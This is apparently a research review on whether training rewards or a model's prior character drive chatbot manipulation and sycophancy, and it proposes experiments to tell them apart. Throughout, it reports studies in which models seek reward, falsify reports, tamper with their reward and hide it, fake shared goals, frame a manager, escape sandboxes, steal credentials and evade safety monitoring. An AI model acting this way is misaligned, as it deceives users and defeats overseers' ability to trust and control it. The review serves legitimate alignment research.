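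*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* makes a model choose between following an instruction and following a hint about reward. In a version that Højmark and colleagues describe, the user asks for a random odd number while a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and a late checkpoint answers 4. Across different wordings, the late checkpoint followed such hints more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after being told that this would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In one case it reasoned that the threat of review was probably a bluff. Commenters on the post disagree about whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the transcripts are too unclear to settle it.

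A hint in a prompt can look like a trick, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what the model believed about its graders. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposite sets of documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

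gap = (rate of the style when graders favor it) − (rate of the style when users favor it).

If the copies used the style 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 points in the graders' favor. The actual gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents instead set users against the company's leadership, the gap stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

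They repeated the comparison, measuring honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then finds that it needs the tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. What the model had learned about graders made little difference to the early checkpoint's behavior but strongly affected the late checkpoint's honesty. A false report can count as manipulation when a person relies on it, but no real person relied on these.

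This is hard to assign to either account. Reinforcement learning apparently gave the model a new disposition to find out what earns reward and do it. Turner's argument doesn't require such a disposition, since he held that reward need not produce a model that pursues reward. A chatbot with this disposition could be candid when it believed doctors were grading it and flatter users when it believed their ratings counted. The evidence comes mainly from one run, although Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that more recent runs also showed more of this reasoning as training continued.

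### Further training that doesn't oppose the character

Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model harmlessness training with reinforcement learning and tested them at intervals. One version had only ordinary supervised training beforehand. The other three had also been trained on documents about Claude's constitution, and two of those had practiced either harmless behavior or talking about their values. The three versions trained on documents kept their advantage over the first. Their good character did not fade under training that rewarded it, as it should have if reinforcement learning wore away whatever came before it.

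OpenAI has some evidence about giving models more capabilities training after safety training. In a passage quoted in the discussion of the toy-environment post, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that models reasoned about reward more often after this added training, though the researchers did not look into it further. One contributor to the same discussion says that *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) showed that training against scheming reduced bad behavior without eliminating it, and that the reduction was partly due to the model learning to behave well when it recognized an alignment test. If later training also makes models better at recognizing tests, their scores could hold steady while their behavior elsewhere gets worse.

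### Sycophancy from one checkpoint to the next

Studies of sycophancy come closer to manipulation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

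| Test | OLMo 3 before and after | Tülu 3 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 63.8%, 67.9% | 45.1%, 45.7% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 81.8%, 93.5% | 92.0%, 93.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 87.9%, 86.8% | 73.7%, 74.0% |

Five of the six changes are small, as the formula predicts for a silent reward, but the odds of OLMo 3 agreeing with users' opinions roughly tripled. The reward may have favored agreement in some way nobody noticed, or the model may have changed for another reason. The scoring also left out replies that reached no clear conclusion, so the score could have changed just because the model became more decisive. Agreement with opinions is also a doubtful case of manipulation, as it was in the experiments of Williams and colleagues.

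Training may change how often a model gives in to pushback more than it changes which questions it gives in on. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models a moral verdict to defend and then had a user push back. They first accounted for how the models answered without pressure, then tested whether the starting model's pattern of yielding helped predict the final model's pattern. For five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, it removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining prediction error. When supervised fine-tuning and preference training came in between, it usually did little to improve the prediction. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone can leave much of an earlier tendency in place, but a run that changed the model only slightly would produce the same result.

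Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, varied the reward directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with another model as judge, and the grading instructions either emphasized or suppressed a value, such as empathy or supportiveness, that was likely to make the judge favor sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the value agreed with users inappropriately only 2.95 percentage points more often. But Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage drug use after a few rounds of training on simulated users' ratings. The likely reason is that those ratings rewarded pleasing the user more than the judge's grades did.

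How much real people reward agreement also varies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by a margin of 23.4 points. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, the annotators slightly favored the less agreeable reply.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew steadily with the number of preference pairs, and that it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the fully trained model. Contrastive preference optimization learns from a fixed set of replies, so this result can't show whether a model's character limits what it would try in reinforcement learning.

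### Why comparing released models doesn't help

Comparing an older chatbot with a newer one that had more reinforcement learning would be much cheaper, but it usually wouldn't isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning, because the two usually also differ in size, pretraining data, rewards and character training. If the newer one flatters less, the extra reinforcement learning may have reduced flattery, or it may have increased flattery by less than better character training reduced it.

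Someone who tested only the released version of o3 could not tell what the capabilities training had done. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that at the late checkpoint, before safety training, o3 took the misaligned action in 95.2% of runs of a test that pushed it to falsify logs. The released model did so in 0.7%. In another test, where a high score would keep the model from being deployed, its rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

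Common tests of sycophancy, which count changed answers, can also show a drop when users influence the model as much as before. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. Suppose the right answer leads the user's wrong one by 2 units of log-odds, and the user's claim moves the model by 3, so the model gives in. If later training raises the lead to 4 and changes nothing else, the model keeps its answer, even though the user's claim still moves it by 3.

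### A dose-response curve for character

Settling the matter requires measuring how manipulation changes with the amount of reinforcement learning within single runs. The wellness company could give one copy of its chatbot a candid character and another an ingratiating one, then train both under the same reward and save checkpoints after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps and so on. It would need to do this twice, once with a reward that favored flattery and once with a reward that favored neither flattery nor candor. At each checkpoint, it would test the copies on new conversations and compare their log-odds of flattering the user.

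The two log-odds would move closer together if the character fades and further apart if it locks in. Percentages would not show this reliably, because the gap between them can change when the gap in log-odds does not. Suppose the copies start at 20% and 1%, which are 3.2 units apart in log-odds. If a reward for flattery adds 3 units to each, they end at 83% and 17%. The percentage gap has grown from 19 to 66 points, although the character has neither faded nor locked in.

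Measuring rare behavior takes many conversations. At a rate of 1%, 300 independent conversations give a standard error of almost 0.6 units of log-odds, which is too large to detect a modest change. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.1. The company would also need several runs of each kind, since a single curve can bend by chance. It should repeat some runs with larger groups of samples to check whether the candid copy stayed candid only because it never tried flattery.

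The company could use the shape of the curve to decide when to do its character training. If the gap halved every 1,000 steps, a run of 5,000 steps would shrink it from 3.2 units to 0.1, and the company would have to repeat the character training along the way or leave it until the end. If the gap stayed level, one round of character training at the start would be enough to preserve it, although a reward for flattery could still make both copies worse.

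## New opportunities to influence people after training

Suppose the wellness company finishes training its chatbot and then uses it to sell subscriptions to a sleep tracker. The chatbot's training included no selling, so if it exaggerates what the tracker can do, training never directly rewarded that exaggeration. Training on user ratings may have taught it a general habit of telling users what they like to hear, or it may have been pushy before anyone rated it.

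On the strong objective-centered account, the chatbot should mislead customers only if training rewarded something similar. On the strong disposition-centered account, it should do so wherever its character inclines it to, whether or not anyone scores the outcome. A researcher can test this by giving models a new chance to influence someone and varying the apparent reward. The model can respond to signs of a reward during such a test, but its weights stay fixed, so no reward changes it.

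The experiments that come closest fall short in different ways. One tested released models, whose training is mostly secret. In the others, researchers trained models to cheat, usually at programming, and then looked for other misconduct, only some of which involved misleading a person.

### Six models in six situations

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They define manipulation much as this report does and make no claims about what the models intended. The models dealt with other models, a scripted buyer or a fictional user, so no real person was a target.

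| Environment | What the researchers counted | Factor with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Moving three jurors at least 10 points, on average, toward a false position | Difficulty |
| Village Commons | Share of tokens held back from a common pool | Framing |
| Sales | Share of false or misleading answers to a buyer's questions | Difficulty |
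| Committee | Favoring a secretly affiliated candidate in a private rating | Difficulty |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding messages on one topic from the user | Framing |

They varied three factors in every environment. Framing was an instruction that ranged from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission. Incentive was what the model stood to gain or lose. Difficulty was how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. In Sales, for example, the easiest products had no defects, and the hardest had several severe ones.

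The effect of difficulty in Sales is therefore partly built into the task, since a seller with a flawless product has no defects to hide. Some of the counts are also doubtful measures of manipulation. A model can keep tokens in Village Commons without misleading anyone. The Committee rating is private and comes before the discussion, so the model has not yet influenced anyone.

Bargaining has a subtler problem, which is that the scoring can count a number as a lie even when the other side knows it is false. Two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If the true values are 1 and 99, the copy with the lower value gets 1 token if it is honest and 50 if it states 99. In one published transcript, a copy of Claude whose true value is 1 admits that its value is below 10. The other copy, whose true value is 80, proposes that both state 80, and the first agrees.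 The scoring counts the first copy's 80 as a lie.

### Rankings that change with the task

If each model had a single trait of manipulativeness, the same models should come out worst in every environment. Zaman and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which for six models without ties is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/35,

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in two environments. It equals 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the ten pairs formed by the first five environments, the average was 0.055, and four pairs were negative. The model that was most manipulative in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

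With only six models, a single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual significance test, and none of the ten exceeded 0.6 in either direction. Their average varies less by chance. If the five rankings were unrelated, it would typically fall within about 0.14 of zero, and it did. This is strong evidence against a single strong trait that governs all five tasks, but it can't rule out a weak one.

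The tasks also measured different things. Debate scores measured efficacy (whether a model moved the jurors), while Sales scores measured propensity (whether it told the truth). Akbulut and colleagues had already found that one doesn't consistently predict the other. Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models under the instruction that permits manipulation, so the rankings partly reflect how readily each model manipulates when permitted.

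The evidence still supports narrower dispositions. In Inbox Triage, an email assistant works for a product manager called Alex, and its instructions pressure it to hide messages on some topic, such as billing complaints, from him. Claude almost never hid them, even with permission. Llama hid them at a rate of 0.72 with permission, and still at about 0.2 when told never to let the topic affect its handling. These rates subtract ordinary mistakes with other messages. GPT-5.5 hid a few when the instruction hinted that it should handle them quietly, and none when the instruction openly allowed it to hide them. A reluctance to conceal things from its own user looks like a real feature of Claude's character, but it doesn't predict what Claude does as a debater assigned the false side.

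These results don't show what caused the differences. The companies trained the six models on different text, with different rewards and different character training, so either account could explain them. It is also unclear which versions were tested, because the published settings list the identifier of GPT-5 for the model labeled GPT-5.5, and that of DeepSeek V3.2 for the one labeled V4 Pro.

### Bans, permission and promised rewards

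Framing had a large effect in Bargaining. The table shows how often each model lied, using figures from Zaman and colleagues' workshop poster.

| Model | Explicit ban | No instruction | Explicit permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 47% |

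A short instruction demanding honesty removed the behavior in all six models, at least in a game where honesty is easy to define. Bans worked less well in Village Commons, where Llama still held back 42% of its tokens. In Debate a ban could hardly work, because the model's role required it to argue for something false.

Incentives mattered most in Bargaining too, where the penalty for misstating a valuation was 0, 80 or 250 points. At 250 points, a model could never gain by lying, and the five models that reason before answering almost stopped. Llama, the only model that doesn't reason first, barely changed, which suggests that it was not working out the payoffs at all.

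In the other environments, the prompt only described a reward. The Sales prompt, for instance, promised 10 or 100 points per sale. The promised points had almost no effect in Sales and Debate, which supports Zaman and colleagues' conclusion that stating an incentive has little effect unless the payoffs change.

That conclusion is too broad, though. A fairer reading is that promises of reward influenced some models in some tasks. The researchers class Committee with Bargaining as an environment where the incentive actually changed the payoffs, but in their list of prompts, the Committee incentive is only a sentence promising points if the favored candidate did well, and models responded to it considerably. In Inbox Triage, the promised reward affected Gemini and Grok about as much as the framing did. The average effect looks small because the other four models barely responded to the reward.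 The researchers also warn that effect sizes aren't comparable between environments, which weakens a comparison between Bargaining and the rest.

### Why a prompted incentive is not a training objective

The objective-centered account is about training rewards, which change the policy π(y | x), where x is the situation and y the reply. A sentence promising points changes only x, so the experimenter observes how the existing policy responds to a new situation. The weak effect of promised points is therefore not evidence against the account.

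The penalty in Bargaining also didn't change the models' weights or take away anything that had counted toward their reward in training. It was more effective, presumably because it changed which move won the game and the reasoning models could calculate that. Their sensitivity to the penalty is a disposition, quite possibly one they acquired through reinforcement learning, since training on problems with checkable answers rewards working out what scores well.

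Whether a model responds to promised points doesn't show where it learned to flatter. It might have learned from ratings even if it ignores the points, or from stories about salesmen even if it tries to earn them. To tell these sources apart, experimenters need a model whose training they control.

### From flattery to altering the reward

Wei and colleagues' AI prosecutor was such a model. It later invented facts when acting as a seller and as a nutritionist, but it was still instructed to persuade in those roles. Experiments on reward hacking test models on tasks that are less like the rewarded one.

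The earliest of them, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded something close to manipulation, echoing the user's political views. A later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. At the end, the model could edit a copy of its own training code to raise its reward, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

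The model edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit it in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the sycophancy away, tampering fell substantially but not to zero. Adding ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The effect was small and the setting was artificial, since the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. Still, rewarding flattery had evidently strengthened a tendency that extended well beyond flattery. Editing the code would also have raised the model's reward, so the result is equally consistent with a model that seeks reward in new ways and a model whose character is generally worse.

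### Broad misalignment, and a partial reproduction

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported a much broader effect in Anthropic's own coding environments, where a model that learned to hack its programming tasks also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the model first learned about several exploits from either synthetic documents or its prompt, and then trained on tasks where those exploits worked. Jose and Stastny report that it pretended to share its trainers' goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful aims.

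Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with four open models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They used hard competitive programming problems and three exploits, one of which ends the program with a success code before any test runs. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most runs. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, only the OLMo models learned to use them.

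Misalignment followed much less reliably, and most of it came from two tests. One of these, the trading assistant scenario in which the model can fabricate a compliance violation by a human manager, is the closest thing to manipulation in this literature. After learning to hack with knowledge from documents, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model framed the manager in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. The 32-billion-parameter model did so in 25% and 15%. The same models gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2 to 4% of the time.

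Both OLMo models framed the manager significantly more often than copies trained on the same problems with the exploits disabled. So rewarding a model for cheating on coding tasks that involve no people can make it more willing to deceive people about a colleague. But the larger gpt-oss model showed little increase when the prompt supplied the exploits, and its overall misalignment fell when Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined documents and prompts.

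Their tests may also understate or overstate the change, since models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Telling a misaligned OLMo model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did, although the samples were small.

### Misconduct that appears when a score is in sight

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and another large open model, Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of coding environments with loopholes. It gave the models no hints about the loopholes. Both learned to hack. They also tried to hack more often in unfamiliar environments, mainly when those environments resembled the training tasks or when the scoring was easy to guess.

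But they scored close to zero on the misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before the training too. Broader misconduct did not appear even when the prompt described hacking as a sign of a broken model, which made every successful hack an act of disobedience as well. Both models do develop emergent misalignment after supervised training on insecure code, so they aren't immune to it.

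The hacking training did make the two Redwood models more sensitive to graders. Højmark and colleagues applied their contrastive test to both models and found that the average gap in favor of whatever style the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b after the training. The gap rose far less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. Because the test measured coding style, it shows only sensitivity to a grader.

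*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the most alarming version of this pattern. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack.

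Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would score well. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its written reasoning during the attacks focused heavily on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

These tests measured hacking and harmful compliance. The closest behavior to manipulation was the model's repeated attempts to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. If the pattern extends to people, a chatbot like Hacker-Opus might describe the sleep tracker honestly in an ordinary conversation but exaggerate once it could see that somebody was counting sales.

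It is unclear why hacking sometimes worsens a model's behavior in general and sometimes only near a grader. Golechha and colleagues suspected that a wider variety of exploits would force a model to learn a general drive for reward, and that this would lead to more misalignment. The Redwood and Hacker-Opus results support the first part of this guess better than the second. Golechha and colleagues also suggested that open models associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, so learning to hack changes their self-concept less. This can't be the whole answer, since Hacker-Opus is presumably a Claude model too. The studies differ in so many ways that learning more will require experiments within a single setup.

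### Permitting the cheating during training

Inoculation prompting provides such an experiment. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behavior, and removes it before using the model. Jose and Stastny credit Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) with introducing the method for supervised training. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, where it prevented the spread of misalignment more reliably than the other remedies they tried.

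Jose and Stastny repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B, with 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. One of their permissive prompts said, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model learned to hack with or without such a prompt. When trained without one, it became more misaligned across the ten measures, which include the trading scenario and whether the model deceives its user on its own initiative. Training with a permissive prompt left it about as well behaved as models that had never learned to hack.

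The reward was the same in both conditions, as was the starting model. On the persona selection model, the difference lies in what the cheating implies about the assistant. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the idea. Each time the model cheats, treat the odds that it is a dishonest character as multiplied by

P(cheats | dishonest) / P(cheats | honest).

Suppose that without permission, a dishonest assistant would cheat 60% of the time and an honest one 5%. The dishonest assistant is then 12 times as likely to cheat. With permission, the two might cheat 90% and 75% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Cheating with permission is therefore very weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest assistant also does what the developer says is fine.

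Alternatively, the model may have learned to tie its bad behavior to the permissive prompt, which the tests then removed. Repeating the tests with that prompt restored would help show whether the misalignment was absent or depended on the prompt.

Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation in OLMo 7B. The highest rates of misconduct on their two most sensitive tests came from runs with permissive prompts. But those runs used a KL penalty, and in their other experiments runs with a penalty tended to show less misalignment, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent. The researchers also used one run per prompt, whereas Jose and Stastny used five per condition.

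Inoculation would be at best a partial remedy for the wellness company. The company could train the chatbot under an instruction that flattery is the goal, in the hope that the chatbot wouldn't become deceptive about subscriptions. But the ratings would still teach it to flatter, and in this case the rewarded behavior is itself the harm. The company can't learn from the coding experiments whether the chatbot would keep flattering users once the instruction was removed.

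### Why documents did not work like a prompt

A prompt can protect a model only during training that the developer controls. Jose and Stastny hoped that documents containing the same argument as the permissive prompt would also protect a model in later training, but the documents left it more misaligned.

They checked whether such documents can steer later training. About 19,000 new documents described models that hack as favoring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge acts by their results. Neither these documents nor the hacking training changed the model's answers much alone, but together they made the answers markedly more consequentialist.

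Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one. Ordinary text had presumably taught the model that people who cheat are also bad in other ways, and 200 million tokens of praise for hacking did not undo that. They suggest that the documents may even have strengthened the link between cheating and other bad traits. On this view, the prompt works by changing what a particular act of cheating means, without changing the model's general view of people who cheat.

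The evidence comes from one model and one set of problems, and the paper acknowledges that a much larger or more specific set of documents might succeed. It also notes that Anthropic includes a form of inoculation in the constitution it uses to train Claude.

It is unclear which side of this line flattery falls on. People judge forgery more harshly than insincere compliments, so flattery may be only weakly associated with general wickedness. Training that rewards flattery might then spread less than training that rewards cheating, and the spread might be easier to limit with documents. But flattery has also long been associated with selling, which could have the opposite effect.

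### Equal rewards with unequal effects

Adding a brief permission to the training prompt changed how far misconduct spread, even though the reward and the starting model stayed the same. Neither the rewards nor the character the model brought into training can explain that difference, which is a problem for the strong versions of both accounts.

A defender of the objective-centered account could reasonably reply that the objective rewarded different behavior in the two models. The prompt is part of the situation in which a response is rewarded, so one model was rewarded for cheating with permission and the other for cheating without it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why only one of those lessons should make a model deceive its user. The explanation has to come from how the model connects cheating to other conduct, and it acquired those connections mostly in pretraining. The disposition-centered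 account predicts that such connections matter, and the experiment with documents about ethics shows that changing them changes the outcome.

The reward still started the process. Models trained on the same problems without loopholes did not become more misaligned the way the hackers did, and Hacker-Opus attacked systems that its starting checkpoint did not attack. When Khursheed and colleagues trained models with a reward that opposed their earlier training, the earlier training limited how far the damage spread more than it limited the rewarded behavior, which also suggests that the reward started the process.

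Hacker-Opus is the hardest case to classify. Its misconduct closely tracked the prospect of reward, as one would expect on the objective-centered account. But the tests gave no reward, only signs of one, so the model was showing a disposition to pursue apparent rewards, which its earlier rewards had built.

Hacker-Opus would have passed an audit that left out visible scores. The wellness company should therefore run its sales test both with and without showing the chatbot that someone is counting subscriptions. It should also run both versions on the checkpoint from before it trained the chatbot on ratings. Some models respond to promised points regardless of what their maker rewarded, and without that comparison the company would blame its ratings for a habit the chatbot already had.

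## A crossed experiment on manipulation, and which parts have been run

The wellness company needs a crossed experiment that varies both its ratings and its chatbot's character to decide which to change. Researchers have run parts of such an experiment, but most of those parts measured something other than manipulation.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Manipulation measured? | Who was influenced |
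|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Which replies users rewarded | Starting model | Yes | Simulated users |
| Wei and colleagues | Penalties, prompts and demonstrations | Trials and base models | Yes | Simulated jurors |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Constitution; opposing reward | Base model | No: harmful answers, cheating, some lying | Nobody |
| Colognese and Ward | Character for, against or neutral on cheating | Reward | No: cheating | Nobody |
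| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining documents about AI | Later training | No: choices in written dilemmas | Nobody |
| OpenAI | Midtraining documents about AI | Reasoning training | Partly: deceptive replies | Nobody |
| Jose and Stastny | Documents; loopholes open or closed | Base model | Partly: one test of framing a manager | Simulated company |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents; fine-tuning examples | Task | No: choice of a ship's crew | Nobody |
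| Højmark and colleagues | Amount of training; beliefs about graders | Training run | Partly: false reports | Simulated officials |
| Zaman and colleagues | Instructions, incentives and difficulty | Trained models | Yes | Simulated parties |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Instructions | Trained model | Yes | 10,101 people |

Only Akbulut and colleagues studied influence over real people, and they changed the model's instructions rather than its training. Baines and colleagues ran the most complete crossed design. In three models, they varied both the fine-tuning mixture and how strongly the documents favored profit or the charter. But their models assigned crews to voyages, a task that gave them nobody to mislead.

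The next table sorts the evidence by reward and prior. A study fills a cell if its researchers gave a model that prior, trained it with that kind of reward, and measured manipulation of a real or simulated person. "Not found" means a literature search found no such study, although one may exist.

| Reward | Manipulative prior | Ordinary prior | Anti-manipulative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for influence | Not found; nearest is Colognese and Ward, on cheating | Williams and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | Wei and colleagues, with a weak prior; strong prior not found |
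| Silent | Not found; nearest is Hu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, on sycophancy | Not found; nearest is Hu and colleagues |
| Penalizes manipulation | Not found; nearest is Hu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Wei and colleagues, with a weak prior; strong prior not found |

Hu and colleagues come close because they measured deception and sycophancy, but their documents described a model that cheats for reward, not one that manipulates people. The weak prior in the right-hand column came from demonstrations of honest persuasion. Even when Wei and colleagues penalized bad strategies, they still rewarded the model for changing the juror's mind. I found no single study that covers all nine cells, and none that trained a model in any of these ways and then tested it on real people.

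### Nine cells and one set of instructions

To fill the grid, the company could make three versions of one open model, each with the same amount of extra training. The first would train on documents and sample conversations about advisers who manipulate their clients, the second on the same kinds of material about candid advisers, and the third on unrelated text.

Each version would then go through reinforcement learning with simulated users who are choosing between two sleep supplements. One supplement works fast but can leave people groggy, and the other is slower and gentler. The user gives her preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward is

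R = Q + λS.

Q scores whether the reply is clear and on topic. S is how far the chatbot moved the user toward its own recommendation, beyond where a balanced fact sheet would have left her. If she would settle at 40 after reading the fact sheet, but a chatbot that recommends the fast supplement takes her to 75, S is 0.35. The reward rises with this excess influence when λ is 1, doesn't depend on it when λ is 0, and falls with it when λ is −1.

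A real company would probably reward all influence, including honest persuasion. The fact sheet is useful here because without it, a candid chatbot could earn the reward for influence with good arguments, and a penalty on influence would teach the chatbot not to change anyone's mind. Q must not include accuracy, since a grader who marked down false claims would penalize one kind of manipulation even when λ was 0. The instructions should be identical in all nine cells and should never tell the chatbot to persuade anyone.

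Saving checkpoints during reinforcement learning makes it possible to compare several amounts of training without further runs. Anthropic similarly varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning in its work on midtraining with a model specification, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, while keeping the midtraining fixed at 41 million tokens. The midtrained models outperformed those without midtraining at every amount of fine-tuning, which a test at only one amount could not have shown.

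At each checkpoint, the company would also test the models on chances to influence users that were not in training, such as selling the sleep tracker or advising a lonely user who asks whether she should see her friends less. It should run each test both with and without a visible count of sales or ratings, because the cheating models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* looked almost normal on evaluations of their character.

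The company should write down its predictions before running these tests, as Zaman and colleagues did for their email environment. They had found that difficulty mattered most in tasks where a model misstates facts, while instructions or incentives mattered most in tasks where it misrepresents or takes actions. Before running the email task, they registered it as the second kind, and all six models behaved as predicted.

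### The interaction between reward and character

Write L for the log-odds of manipulation in a cell. The interaction is the effect of the paying reward under one prior minus its effect under another:

I = [L(paying, manipulative) − L(silent, manipulative)] − [L(paying, anti-manipulative) − L(silent, anti-manipulative)].

The additive formula predicts that I is zero when the rewards, the effective β and the amount of training are the same. Here is a made-up result that fits it.

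| Made-up rates of manipulation | Silent reward | Paying reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative prior | 20% | 60% |
| Anti-manipulative prior | 2% | 11% |

In the top row, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a sixfold increase, or 1.8 units of log-odds. In the bottom row, they rise from about 0.020 to 0.124, also about sixfold, so I is close to zero. The increases are 40 and 9 percentage points, and that difference could be mistaken for an interaction.

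These numbers would be evidence against both strong accounts. If only the objective mattered, the two priors would produce the same manipulation rate under the reward that ignores manipulation. Switching to the reward that favors manipulation would not change either prior's rate if only the disposition mattered.

Now suppose the other three cells stay as they are and the bottom-right cell comes out differently. The figures are again made up.

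| Anti-manipulative prior, paying reward | Interaction | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | The character blocked the reward's effect, or training never sampled manipulation |
| 11% | About 0 | Reward and character add |
| 60% | −2.5 | The reward erased the character's advantage |

The last result resembles what Khursheed and colleagues found with harmful requests, where character-trained models nearly caught up with the untreated one. To interpret the first result, the company would have to count the manipulative replies the model produced during training. Averaging over very different conversations can also create an interaction that no single conversation shows, so the analysis should give each test conversation its own baseline.

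Interactions that involve the penalty are harder to measure. If the penalty cut the odds sixfold, the candid model's rate would fall from 2% to about 0.3%, and 430 conversations would contain only one or two manipulative ones. The company would need about 10,000 conversations to measure that rate reasonably well.

The additive formula makes no prediction about the untrained opportunities. An interaction there would mean that how the effects of training spread depends on the model's disposition. For example, rewarding influence over supplements might make an ingratiating model exaggerate about the tracker, while a candid model applied its new habit only to supplements.

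### Conversations are cheap and training runs are not

Suppose one model manipulates users in 5% of conversations and another in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²,

or about 430 independent conversations with each model. Several replies from one conversation don't count separately, because the replies depend on each other.

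This calculation compares two particular models, but the company wants to compare two ways of training a model. Repeating the same training can give quite a different result. Golechha and colleagues did pairs of runs in which models learned to cheat and then framed a manager. These pairs suggest that the standard deviation between runs, in log-odds, is very roughly 0.75 for the smaller OLMo model and 0.45 for the larger.

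If the standard deviation is 0.5, detecting 5% against 10% takes about eight training runs per cell with 430 conversations each. With unlimited conversations, it would still take about seven runs. Error bars can hide the variation between training runs. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports one comparison from a single training run, and its error bars cover only the uncertainty in the evaluation. Anthropic trained its models four times and based its error bars on the averages of the four runs.

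Zaman and colleagues' results show how much the choice of unit can matter. Their distinction between kinds of task fitted 35 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, but there were only six environments. When they accounted for this in the statistical test, the difference was not significant (p = 0.106).

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four cells. With four runs per cell, the experiment would probably detect the interaction of 1.8 in the made-up example, but detecting one of 0.75 would take about sixteen runs per cell. A result near zero from four runs per cell would have a margin of error of about 1.2 units, so it would be poor evidence that the effects of reward and character simply add.

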